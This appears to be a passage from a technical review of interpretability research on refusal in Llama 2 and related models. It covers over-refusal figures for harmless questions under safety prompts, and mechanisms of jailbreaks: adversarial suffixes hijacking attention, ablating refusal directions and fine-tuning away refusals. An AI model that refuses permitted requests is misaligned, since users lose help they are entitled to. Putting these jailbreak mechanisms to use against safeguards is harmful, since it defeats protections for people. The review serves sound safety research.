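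On Llama 2, the two scores generally rose together for refused harmful and accepted harmless requests, but not for refused harmless or accepted harmful ones. Refused harmless requests had negative harmfulness scores, which suggests that Llama 2 can refuse a question because of its wording even when the hidden states represent it as harmless. Many accepted harmful requests still had positive harmfulness scores, so the hidden states apparently contained the information that these requests were harmful, but the model answered anyway.

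Some of the accepted harmful requests did not score above zero, though, so Llama 2 may have failed to recognise them as harmful. The researchers call the scores the model's "beliefs", but that term overstates what they measure, which is closeness to two averages. The researchers acknowledge that zero may not be the right dividing line, because the groups are likely to overlap.

The scores also depend on which requests define the centres. The researchers used the harmfulness score as a detector called Latent Guard. The Llama 2 version correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a set of conversations unlike the requests that defined its centres. A positive score is therefore more convincing for prompts similar to those requests than for unfamiliar kinds of text.

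### Are the two directions really different?

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the hidden states of new requests had an average similarity to the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused them and −0.14 when it accepted them.

A low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that hidden states vary along far fewer dimensions at the decision token, where a model commits to its reply, than at tokens in the text itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective number of dimensions was about 10 at the decision token and more than 35 in the text. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the architecture itself therefore favours nearly perpendicular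 directions for content and decisions. This argument concerns moral content in four newer models, but the same caution seems to apply to harmfulness in Llama 2.

The average may also hide a lot of variation between layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated most clearly in the late layers. Llama 2 could have a similar pattern behind its average of 0.1.

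Steering tests more directly whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, one layer at a time, and counted refusals. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the requests. With the refusal direction, the model refused all of them at layer 11.

Layer 9 was also the best layer for the harmfulness direction on Llama 2, but adding this direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction. Qwen2 showed a similar gap. The researchers suggest that models use the harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that this signal isn't always enough alone. This is plausible, but the harmfulness direction may instead have given a weaker push, because the researchers added each direction at its original length.

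The strong result on Llama 3 would be weaker evidence that perceived harm leads to refusal if the model's harmfulness and refusal directions overlap in the middle layers, as they do in Llama 3.1. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 would then also add some of the refusal direction.

### The reply inversion task

When steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse, the refusals can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm should produce a positive answer. They described a user's request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

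The correct reply to a harmless request is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", while subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model reply "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is the best causal evidence in the paper. The harmfulness direction can make a model decline an ordinary request, yet in this task it produces an affirmative reply. Both effects would be hard to explain if the direction only promoted negative or apologetic words. The refusal direction came much closer to doing only that, whatever the question was.

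However, the researchers added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. The refusal direction had almost no effect when they added it only to the original request, so they added it to the whole input, including the closing tokens. Some of the difference in the results could come from this difference in placement. A comparison with random directions of the same length would also help, because adding any large enough vector might change a one-word answer.

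The main results come from Qwen2, including tests with other wordings of the question, and Llama 3 gave consistent results with a question adapted to it. The paper reports no inversion results for Llama 2. It adapts the wording to each model because smaller models sometimes ignored the question about harm and answered the original request, but it does not say whether Llama 2 is missing for this reason.

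In the Qwen2 experiments, harmfulness directions also varied with the type of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the category's refusal direction. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made Qwen2 judge requests in that category as harmless every time, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked 32% of the time. A general harmfulness direction is therefore an average over somewhat different signals, and using that average across all categories worked 52% of the time.

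Llama 2's harmfulness directions were more alike across categories than those of the two newer models, so a single direction summarizes harmfulness better in Llama 2. However, the researchers did not report the same steering test on Llama 2.

### What fine-tuning changes

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, it should be possible to train a model to stop refusing without making it treat harmful requests as harmless. Zhao and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a model, or continuing its training, on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They had obtained the answers by steering the model against its refusal direction.

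After fine-tuning, the model accepted harmful requests that it had not seen in training. Its harmfulness scores on those requests barely changed, even with the largest training set. The paper doesn't identify the model in this experiment, so the result isn't specific evidence about Llama 2.

Fine-tuning also left the refusal direction largely intact, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers compared hidden states at the last prompt token for harmless requests and for harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now accepted. The model was answering both groups, so the difference between their hidden states could not reflect a difference in behaviour. Yet steering along that difference still made the model refuse harmless requests, although the effect weakened somewhat as the number of training examples increased.

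This suggests that the last prompt token carries more than the model's final choice. It may still hold a signal that would normally lead to refusal, with fine-tuning changing how the later layers use it. If so, the division between harmfulness at one token and refusal at another is only approximate.

### How far the result applies to Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof that models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and they acknowledge that the two may be interleaved in other ways. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so their results provide little evidence about the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 chat. They also did not study how individual layers or neurons produce either signal.

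Later work makes it less likely that the separation is unique to their three models. Chua and colleagues reported similar directions in five model families and extended their analysis to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that harmfulness directions were only weakly similar to refusal-related ones during attacks spread over several messages. It calls the two "partially distinct", which is probably more accurate than calling them fully separate.

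There is less evidence about how recognising harm leads to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, by copying parts of its moral representation between matched requests. Copying larger parts had more influence on the model's moral judgments, but the influence on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal rather than the model's wider moral knowledge. But a comparison across models found that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B drew on broader moral content, so the link may differ between models. The study did not include Llama 2.

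If a jailbroken request to Llama 2 has a high harmfulness score and a low refusal score, the model has probably recognised the harm without refusing. These two scores can't show whether the attack stopped the harmfulness signal from reaching the closing tokens or left that route intact and suppressed refusal by some other means.

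## What does a safety system prompt do to the hidden states?

Llama 2 chat refuses more when Meta's original safety system prompt is present. The prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests, or it might just make the model more likely to refuse. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested both explanations on Llama 2 7B chat and seven other models of about the same size. They concluded that safety prompts increase refusal and do not clearly improve recognition. Their conclusion is probably right for most of these models, but Llama 2 is the hardest to judge because it refused every harmful question in their main test even without a safety prompt.

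### A matched set of questions

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write pairs of "How to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that share a verb. In one pair, the harmful question is how to dispose of evidence after a crime, and the harmless one is how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. This left 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8. A difference between the two groups' hidden states therefore can't come from format, length or verb, but it could still come from other words, such as "evidence" and "crime".

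The models answered each question under four conditions: no safety prompt, Meta's default prompt, a similar prompt from the AI company Mistral, and only the first two sentences of Meta's prompt. The researchers sampled 20 answers each time. For harmless questions, they searched the answers for refusal phrases. For harmful questions, they used Meta's Llama Guard classifier and counted every answer it rated safe as a refusal.

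They recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token after the final layer, then ran PCA on all eight groups together (two kinds of question under four conditions). In Llama 2, the first two components account for 37% and 18% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot shows about 55% of it.

### What moved and what did not

Without a safety prompt, a straight line through the plot largely separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones. The safety prompts did not noticeably improve this separation, and the next four components showed no improvement either. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence against the recognition explanation.

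The safety prompts moved the hidden states of harmful and harmless questions in similar directions. To see whether this was towards refusal, the researchers labelled each hidden state with the share of refusals among its 20 answers, then fitted a logistic regression to find a direction along which the chance of refusal rises. They call this the refusal direction, but they fitted it within a few principal components, so it is not the same as the difference of means used in other studies. The prompts usually moved the hidden states at least partly in this direction, especially for harmful questions.

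The movement towards refusal adds little to what the answers already show. The model predicts its first word from this hidden state, so anything that makes it more likely to open with a refusal will almost inevitably move the state towards refusal.

The lack of extra separation is more informative, but the researchers looked for it at the last prompt token. Zhao and colleagues later found that this token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse, while harmfulness shows up more clearly at the last instruction token. The system prompt comes before the user's message, so it could sharpen the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token without changing this plot much.

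A safety prompt also had little room to improve the model's recognition of harmful requests, because the researchers had removed doubtful cases from the questions. They acknowledge that real requests can be ambiguous. A safety prompt might help a model recognise a disguised harmful request even if it doesn't help with an obvious one.

### Why Llama 2 shows so little

The table gives the percentage of questions that produced an unwanted answer. A question appears to count if at least one of its 20 answers was unwanted.

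| Model | Harmful questions answered: no prompt | Harmful questions answered: default prompt | Harmless questions refused: no prompt | Harmless questions refused: default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Orca 2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
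| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |

Llama 2 gave no harmful answers under any condition, so this test can't show whether a safety prompt makes it safer. The prompts' only visible effect on its behaviour was to raise false refusals from 4% of harmless questions to 21% with the default prompt, 11% with Mistral's and 10% with the shortened one.

The rise looks smaller when counted by individual answers. Without a safety prompt, 54 of Llama 2's 2,000 answers to harmless questions were refusals (2.7%), compared with 112 with the default prompt (5.6%) and 86 with each of the other prompts (4.3%). The refusals without a prompt came from four questions, which the model refused about two times in three, while those with the default prompt were spread over 21 questions, refused about one time in four on average. The default prompt seems mostly to have made the model occasionally refuse questions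 it otherwise always answered.

The effect is larger on harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) reports that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of 250 such questions with its default prompt and 14% without it. Removing the prompt also reduced partial refusals from 21.6% to 15.6%. A Mistral model refused almost none of these questions without a safety prompt and fully refused 9.6% with one.

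Llama 2's hidden states are also hard to interpret because the model refused all the harmful questions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The two clusters could reflect whether a question is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or both. Mistral Instruct v0.1 and OpenChat 3.5 are more useful for telling these apart, because without a safety prompt, about half of their answers to harmful questions were unsafe. Even so, their hidden states largely separated harmful from harmless questions. Adding the default prompt cut the number of harmful questions they answered by more than two thirds, without clearly improving that separation.

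The refusal explanation fits those models well. They already encoded information about harm, but it often didn't lead them to refuse, and the prompt made it do so more often. It is reasonable to apply the same explanation to Llama 2, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the other models.

### Training a better safety prompt

If a safety prompt pushes all questions towards refusal, a better one would push only the harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues tried to build such a prompt with a method called Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). It starts with the vectors for the tokens of an ordinary safety prompt and adjusts them without changing the model's weights. The adjustments are so small that when the researchers converted 24 optimised prompts back into their nearest tokens, 18 matched the original text exactly.

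DRO scores each hidden state *x* with *f_r(x)*, the log-odds of refusal from the fitted regression. For a given question, let *x_0* be the hidden state with the original prompt and *x_θ* the hidden state with the adjusted one. The change in the refusal score is

$$\Delta = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$$

and the refusal loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\Delta) & \text{if the question is harmful} \\ -\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

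For a harmful question, a change of +2 gives a loss of about 0.13, while a change of −2 gives about 2.13. Training therefore raises the refusal score of harmful questions and lowers that of harmless ones. The full loss has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + \beta \mathcal{L}_U$$

The recognition loss, *L_h*, has the same form but uses a regression fitted to harmfulness instead of refusal. The last term, *L_U*, penalises changes outside the four principal components that DRO works with, because such changes could make the model's answers worse. *L_U* has a weight, β, of 0.001.

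On 100 new harmless questions, Llama 2 refused 1% with no system prompt, 19% with the default prompt and 5% with the optimised one. The default prompt also made its ordinary answers worse. On 100 everyday instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked Llama 2's answer over an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time with no system prompt, 47% with the default prompt and 54% with the optimised one. Llama 2 answered at most 1% of harmful requests in all these conditions, so DRO mainly undid some of the damage from the default prompt.

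Another approach changes the model instead of the prompt. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* describes extracting a direction for false refusals, subtracting the part it shares with the direction for genuine refusals, and ablating what remains.

The researchers also tested the two explanations more directly by leaving out one of DRO's losses at a time. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 varied harmful requests, the eight models complied with an average of 9.8% under the default prompt and 1.6% under the full DRO version. The rate was 1.8% without the recognition loss, but 7.8% without the refusal loss, which is not much better than the default prompt. Training the prompt to separate harmful from harmless questions had little effect on compliance unless the training also pushed harmful questions towards refusal.

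This pattern does not hold for Llama 2. Its compliance was already too low to improve, and its false refusals fell from 19% to 7% whichever of the two losses the researchers removed. This is probably because Llama 2 refused all the harmful training questions and few of the harmless ones, so regressions fitted to harm and to refusal would have produced nearly the same boundary. Training on either loss would then have much the same effect.

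Zheng and colleagues also tried adversarial suffixes optimised against Llama 2 chat. They used the same suffixes on all eight models, with 100 requests from AdvBench. Average compliance was 54.1% with no prompt, 13.3% with the default prompt and 3.1% with an optimised version of it. For Llama 2, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. A difference of two requests is too small to show that the prompt protects Llama 2, and these suffixes were evidently weak against it. In other tests, suffixes tailored to each request have succeeded far more often, even with the default prompt.

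A prompt trained instead in the conventional way, on examples of good and bad answers, made Llama 2 much less safe in this test. It raised compliance under the suffix attack to 27%. So the text or vectors in front of a request can weaken Llama 2's refusals as well as strengthen them.

### Do current models show the same pattern?

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked a similar question about newer models, using only their answers. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

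$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Discriminability, *d′*, is high when the model refuses unsafe requests but not safe ones. The criterion, *c*, measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means a model that refuses more of everything.

In Zheng and colleagues' counts, Vicuna refused 97% of harmful questions and 0.25% of harmless ones without a system prompt. With the default prompt, it refused 99.7% and 2.4%. The prompt made Vicuna more willing to refuse (*c* fell from about 0.4 to −0.4), but its refusals did not separate harmful from harmless questions any better (*d′* stayed at about 4.7).

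In OpenChat 3.5, by contrast, refusals of harmful questions rose from 52% to 99%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 0.1%. This raised *d′* from about 3.5 to 5.4, although estimates based on rates this close to 0% and 100% are rough. A prompt can evidently make a model's refusals track harm better without visibly improving the separation in its hidden states. This would be expected if the model had already recognised the harm but had not been acting on it.

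Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail. Once the other factors were accounted for, the choice of priority explained 28.6% of the remaining variation in the criterion, but only 8.0% in discriminability. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under prompts that prioritised refusal than under prompts that prioritised answering. More detailed prompts also increased willingness to refuse, but had no significant effect on discriminability.

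These results support the 2024 findings about behaviour and extend them to models such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-6 Astra. They support the claim about hidden states only indirectly. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that they measured refusals, not the ability to recognise harm. Their main analysis compared system prompts with one another and left out the condition with no system prompt, whereas Zheng and colleagues studied the effect of adding one. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test Llama 2, and they tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

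*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which studied newer models, found that training after the base-model stage mainly strengthens how models write refusal into their hidden states and does less to improve how they recognize harmfulness. If so, safety training and safety prompts act on a similar part of the process. But the study examined training, so it can't confirm what a system prompt does.

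### Refusals without the refusal direction

In the simplest version of the refusal explanation, a safety prompt strengthens the usual refusal signal. If that were all it did, the prompt should have no effect once that signal is removed. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited Llama 2 models, which lack the refusal direction, with and without the default system prompt. The table gives the attack success rates.

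| Edited model | No system prompt | Default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 62.9% | 4.4% |

Even after the edit removed the direction, the system prompt cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 3.5 in the 7B model and 14 in the 70B model, so this reduction can't depend on that direction. Some of the failed attacks may not have ended in a refusal, though.

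Arditi and colleagues first suspected that the wording of Meta's prompt was responsible, because edited Qwen models had kept a high success rate with their own system prompt, which only tells the model to be a helpful assistant. When they gave these models Meta's prompt, the success rate fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model.

Arditi and colleagues then tried 12 system prompt settings on the edited Llama 2 7B. The average success rate was 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. One of the 12 settings was no system prompt. If Llama 2's success rate was about 80% there, as it was in the main test, the other 11 averaged about 25%. They suggest that Llama 2 may simply be more responsive to system prompts than other models, and say that a more systematic study would be needed to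 find out.

The prompt could therefore work in at least two ways. One is through a different refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues extracted their direction from requests without a system prompt, and refusals that depend on a stated rule may partly use another direction. In a small forum experiment, Llama 2 still refused policy-related requests after a direction for safety refusals was ablated. In newer models, Joad and colleagues suppressed many kinds of refusal at once by ablating a direction built from a mixture of all of them. Nobody in these studies tried that on Llama 2 with its safety prompt in place.

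The other route is ordinary instruction-following. The system prompt forbids harmful content, and the edited model may follow that rule much as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. This would explain why Llama 2's results varied so much with the system prompt. It would also mean that the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without the refusal direction, since it couldn't apply the rule otherwise.

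Leftover refusals also occur in models other than Llama 2. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that removing a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 70B reduced its refusals of harmful prompts only from 71% to 59%, and that similar removals in Qwen and Gemma models increased refusals.

Zheng and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish the two routes, because both would move the final hidden state towards refusal. A better test would run the same requests through the edited Llama 2 with and without the safety prompt, measure harmfulness at the last instruction token, and then ablate whatever the prompt added. Until someone does this, the system prompt used in a jailbreak study matters a good deal, because an attack that only suppresses the usual refusal direction could work on Llama 2 without the safety prompt and fail with it.

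## What does an adversarial suffix do inside the model?

An adversarial suffix comes after the user's request, unlike a safety system prompt, which comes before it. The suffix is therefore right next to the closing tokens, where part of the refusal signal forms. The best evidence suggests that a suffix works mainly by making these tokens take in information from it instead of from the request, which weakens the refusal signal. But that evidence comes mostly from Gemma and Qwen models. The most detailed study of suffixes in Llama 2 chat traced the connections that help produce the word "Sure", and its main result is weaker than it looks.

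### Why the first word matters

GCG, the standard suffix search, doesn't look for a harmful answer directly. It looks for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening more likely, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the subject of the request. If *x* is the whole prompt and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of that opening, the search tries to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

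The less probable a token is, the more it adds to the loss. When a model is about to refuse, most of the loss probably comes from the first token. In a hypothetical case where "Sure" has a probability of 0.001, it adds 6.9 to the loss. If each later token has a probability of 0.9 once "Sure" is in place, each adds about 0.1. The search therefore lowers the loss most by making "Sure" more likely as the first token, which the model predicts from the hidden state of the last prompt token.

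An affirmative first word does not guarantee a harmful answer, because a model can agree to help and then refuse in the next sentence. Suffixes also fail more often than they succeed against Llama 2 chat. In the HarmBench results that Arditi and colleagues report, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded 34.5% of the time on the 7B model, 28.0% on the 13B and 36.0% on the 70B, all with the default system prompt. A study of only successful suffixes covers just the requests on which the search found a weakness.

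### The connections behind "Sure"

In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit in Llama 2 7B chat, a small part of the network that can reproduce a behaviour on its own. The behaviour was starting the answer to a jailbroken request with "Sure". They took harmful requests from HarmBench, found suffixes with an improved version of GCG, and built two datasets, one about hacking and theft and one about harmful requests in general. They used 100 prompts to find a circuit and another 50 to test it. The prompts included a one-line system prompt about being helpful, respectful and honest, which is much shorter than Meta's default.

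Mehrbod and colleagues counted 1,592,881 connections, or edges, in the model, each running from one component's output to a later component's input. Testing every edge with a separate run would take too long, so they compared two faster methods.

Edge attribution patching estimates how much the loss would change if an edge carried nothing. If *e* is the vector that the edge carries, the estimate is

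$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (0 - e)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e}$$

If an edge carries (2, 0) and the gradient of the loss is (−0.5, 1), removing the edge would raise the loss by an estimated 1, which should make "Sure" less likely. The method scores all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores. Because it scores each edge separately, it can miss edges that matter only in combination.

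Subnetwork probing avoids this problem by training a mask over all the edges together, with a penalty for each edge it keeps. Among circuits that kept less than about 10% of the edges, those from subnetwork probing reproduced the jailbreak behaviour well, while those from edge attribution patching reproduced it poorly. The size of the gap is uncertain because the published curves use a different measure for each method. One shows how well the circuit predicts the expected answer, and the other shows how closely its predictions match the full model's.

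For their main experiment, Mehrbod and colleagues used subnetwork probing with 5% of the network's edges. That is still about 80,000 edges, too many for a readable explanation of the jailbreak.

Mehrbod and colleagues also drew much smaller circuits, with 0.05% of the edges (about 800). For each of the most important heads and MLPs, they listed the two tokens that activated it most strongly. Across the circuit, these tokens came from the system prompt, the request and the suffix. They take this as support for the competing objectives explanation of jailbreaks.

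This is weak evidence for competition. A model has to read the request to answer it, so we would expect components to respond to every part of the prompt even without competition. Evidence of competition would need to show some parts of the circuit pushing towards "Sure" while others push towards a refusal. Comparing the circuit with one for the same requests without a suffix would also help.

### What removing the circuit shows

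Mehrbod and colleagues then removed the 5% circuit by setting its edges to zero. The damaged model produced nonsense when it wrote whole answers, so they used it only to choose the first token and let the original model write the rest. As a baseline, they replaced the first token with a random one. The table gives the share of jailbroken prompts that ended in a refusal.

| How the first token was chosen | Hacking and theft | Harmful requests in general |
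|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 30% |
| Without the circuit for one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Without the circuit for three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, removing the circuit can reduce attack success by up to 80%. This figure appears to come from the bottom right of the table, but the 80% there is a refusal rate, not a reduction in attack success. The two would be equal only if the intact model never refused these prompts, and the table has no row for the intact model.

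The random-token baseline weakens the claim further, because disrupting the first word without any knowledge of the circuit led to refusals on 30% of the general prompts. Removing the circuit raised that rate by at most 50 percentage points, and the gain on the hacking prompts was only 20 points. If each rate comes from 50 prompts, the one-token circuit's advantage on hacking was 18 refusals to 14, which could easily be chance.

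Even the random-token baseline may be too easy to beat, because a random token rarely starts a refusal. Llama 2 begins its refusals with "I", and the model without the circuit tended to open with phrases such as "I cannot". Removing the circuit may therefore work mainly by replacing "Sure" with "I", after which the original model continues with a refusal. A tougher baseline would block "Sure" and use the intact model's next most likely token. If that produced just as many refusals, finding the circuit would have added little.

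Mehrbod and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the model still performs ordinary tasks without the circuit. It might start its answers to harmless questions with "I cannot" too. They further acknowledge that the damaged model often repeated tokens and almost always produced the same output, which makes it harder to argue that they had removed something specific to jailbreaks.

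In the baseline, where the answer began with a random token, the model still did not refuse about 70% of the prompts. Some of those answers may have been harmless or garbled, but the result suggests that the suffix does more than put "Sure" at the start.

### The refusal signal under a suffix

The circuit study doesn't measure whether a suffix weakens the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues measured this in 2024, but on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models, and with only one suffix. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last prompt token with the refusal direction.

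The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The random suffixes served as a control, showing that extra text at the end of a request does not lower the similarity by itself.

Arditi and colleagues then picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. All eight were in layers 10 to 14. At the last prompt token, these heads normally attend mostly to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, their attention moved to the suffix, and they added much less to the refusal direction. The shift in attention plausibly explains the smaller contribution, because a head's output depends on the tokens it attends to, and these heads were attending less to the harmful words. But the experiment only measured the heads,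 and did not redirect their attention back to the instruction to test whether the model would refuse again.

In Llama 2 7B chat, removing the six heads that can trigger a refusal did not stop the model from refusing. If Llama 2 has many routes to refusal, a suffix would have to affect most of them, not just a few heads. Arditi and colleagues' analysis ran from the refusal direction back to the attention of individual heads, but no study appears to have repeated all of it on Llama 2.

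The result also leaves open whether the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues contrast it with *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, which found that suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Deciding between the two hypotheses for Llama 2 requires measuring harmfulness scores on prompts with suffixes.

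### How a suffix takes over the closing tokens

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used causal experiments to test where in the model a suffix acts. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and checked some results on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not on Llama 2.

In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 successful suffix attacks and blocked the prompt's closing tokens from attending to the suffix, leaving the rest of the prompt alone. The attacks then almost always failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the first words of the answer, stopped the attacks only occasionally.

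To test whether blocking stopped attacks only by preventing the suffix from producing "Sure", Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an affirmative opening themselves and repeated the experiment. For most suffixes, blocking the closing tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks that had worked with that opening. Many suffixes also made the model comply more often than the supplied opening did alone. A suffix therefore has an effect beyond the first word, even though the search optimises only the opening.

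Another test paired failed and successful attacks on the same 300 instructions. Copying the attention outputs at the closing tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The suffix's influence on these few tokens was thus almost always necessary for the jailbreak and usually sufficient.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last prompt token. Let *y* be the total attention output there in one layer, and *y_T* the part of it that comes from a group of tokens *T*. The group's dominance is

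$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

and the dominance of all the tokens adds up to 1. For example, if the total is (4, 0), with (3, 1) from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request, the suffix's dominance is 0.75 and the request's is 0.25. This is more informative than attention weights alone, because it also counts what the attention brings in.

In one example, a request about making a bomb, the request's contribution faded from about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Across 30 harmful instructions, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this effect "hijacking."

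Hijacking alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. Suffixes that worked on many requests tended to have higher dominance, but the correlation was moderate (0.55 at layer 20). These suffixes also tended to have higher dominance in attacks that the model refused, so a suffix can be highly dominant and still fail.

The researchers also tried reversing the effect. They took the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the closing tokens and reduced each to a tenth of its original weight. On a set of attack prompts that each model had answered about 60% of the time, the attacks' success rate fell to 9.3% for Gemma 2, 16.3% for Qwen2.5 and 23.7% for Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary tasks dropped by about two points at most.

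These results explain how a model can stop responding to the harm in a request and still answer on the right subject. The request loses its influence at the closing tokens, which determine whether the model refuses, but later tokens of the answer can still attend to it. This explanation is less certain for Llama 2, which still refused most plain harmful requests without its closing tokens and so may depend on them less than Gemma does.

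### Does attention shift in Llama 2 as well?

*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama 2 7B chat, last-layer attention to the suffix rose as attacks became more successful, while attention to the request and system prompt generally fell. This matches part of Arditi and colleagues' result, but it is a correlation and does not involve the refusal direction. It could also help explain why a safety system prompt protects the model less under attack, since the model may be attending to it less.

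*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports a gradual loss of attention to the unsafe request across several models and jailbreak methods, and calls the phenomenon universal. It also finds that two existing defences worked better the more they restored that attention.

An experiment on Llama 2 7B chat gives a reason to doubt that attention to the adversarial text fully explains why jailbreaks work. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared successful attacks that put the adversarial text after the request with successful attacks that put it before. When the text came after, the later layers attended more to it, as in earlier work. When it came before, most layers still attended mainly to the request, yet the jailbreak worked. The adversarial text got relatively more attention in the earlier layers.

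This kind of jailbreak therefore doesn't require a large shift of attention in the later layers. Some of the shift under a suffix may happen because the suffix is closer to the answer than the request is. However, Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the answer, whereas Arditi and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt, so the request could dominate in one place and lose influence in the other. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest combining attention with measurements such as the refusal direction, which would be particularly useful for Llama 2.

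### Which concepts shift, and what happens when researchers push them back

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, studied many more directions than the refusal direction. They had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and used the difference of means for each pair as a direction. They applied GCG-style suffixes to prompts for Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and measured how the hidden state at the last prompt token changed along each direction.

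In Qwen3, the ten largest shifts on AdvBench all went from a safe concept to its unsafe opposite, such as from refusing help with bioweapons to providing it. In Llama 3.1, the largest shifts included one towards gaming a reward model, but also one from "inclusive design" to "exclusive design".

A concept's name may not describe what changed in the model. One of Qwen3's largest shifts was towards fulfilling harmful requests written in cipher, although the requests were in plain English. The directions overlap a great deal, so one general change from refusing to complying could shift the readings for many concepts at once. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading may come from a related direction. They also compared each prompt only with the same prompt without a suffix, whereas Arditi and colleagues used random suffixes as a control.

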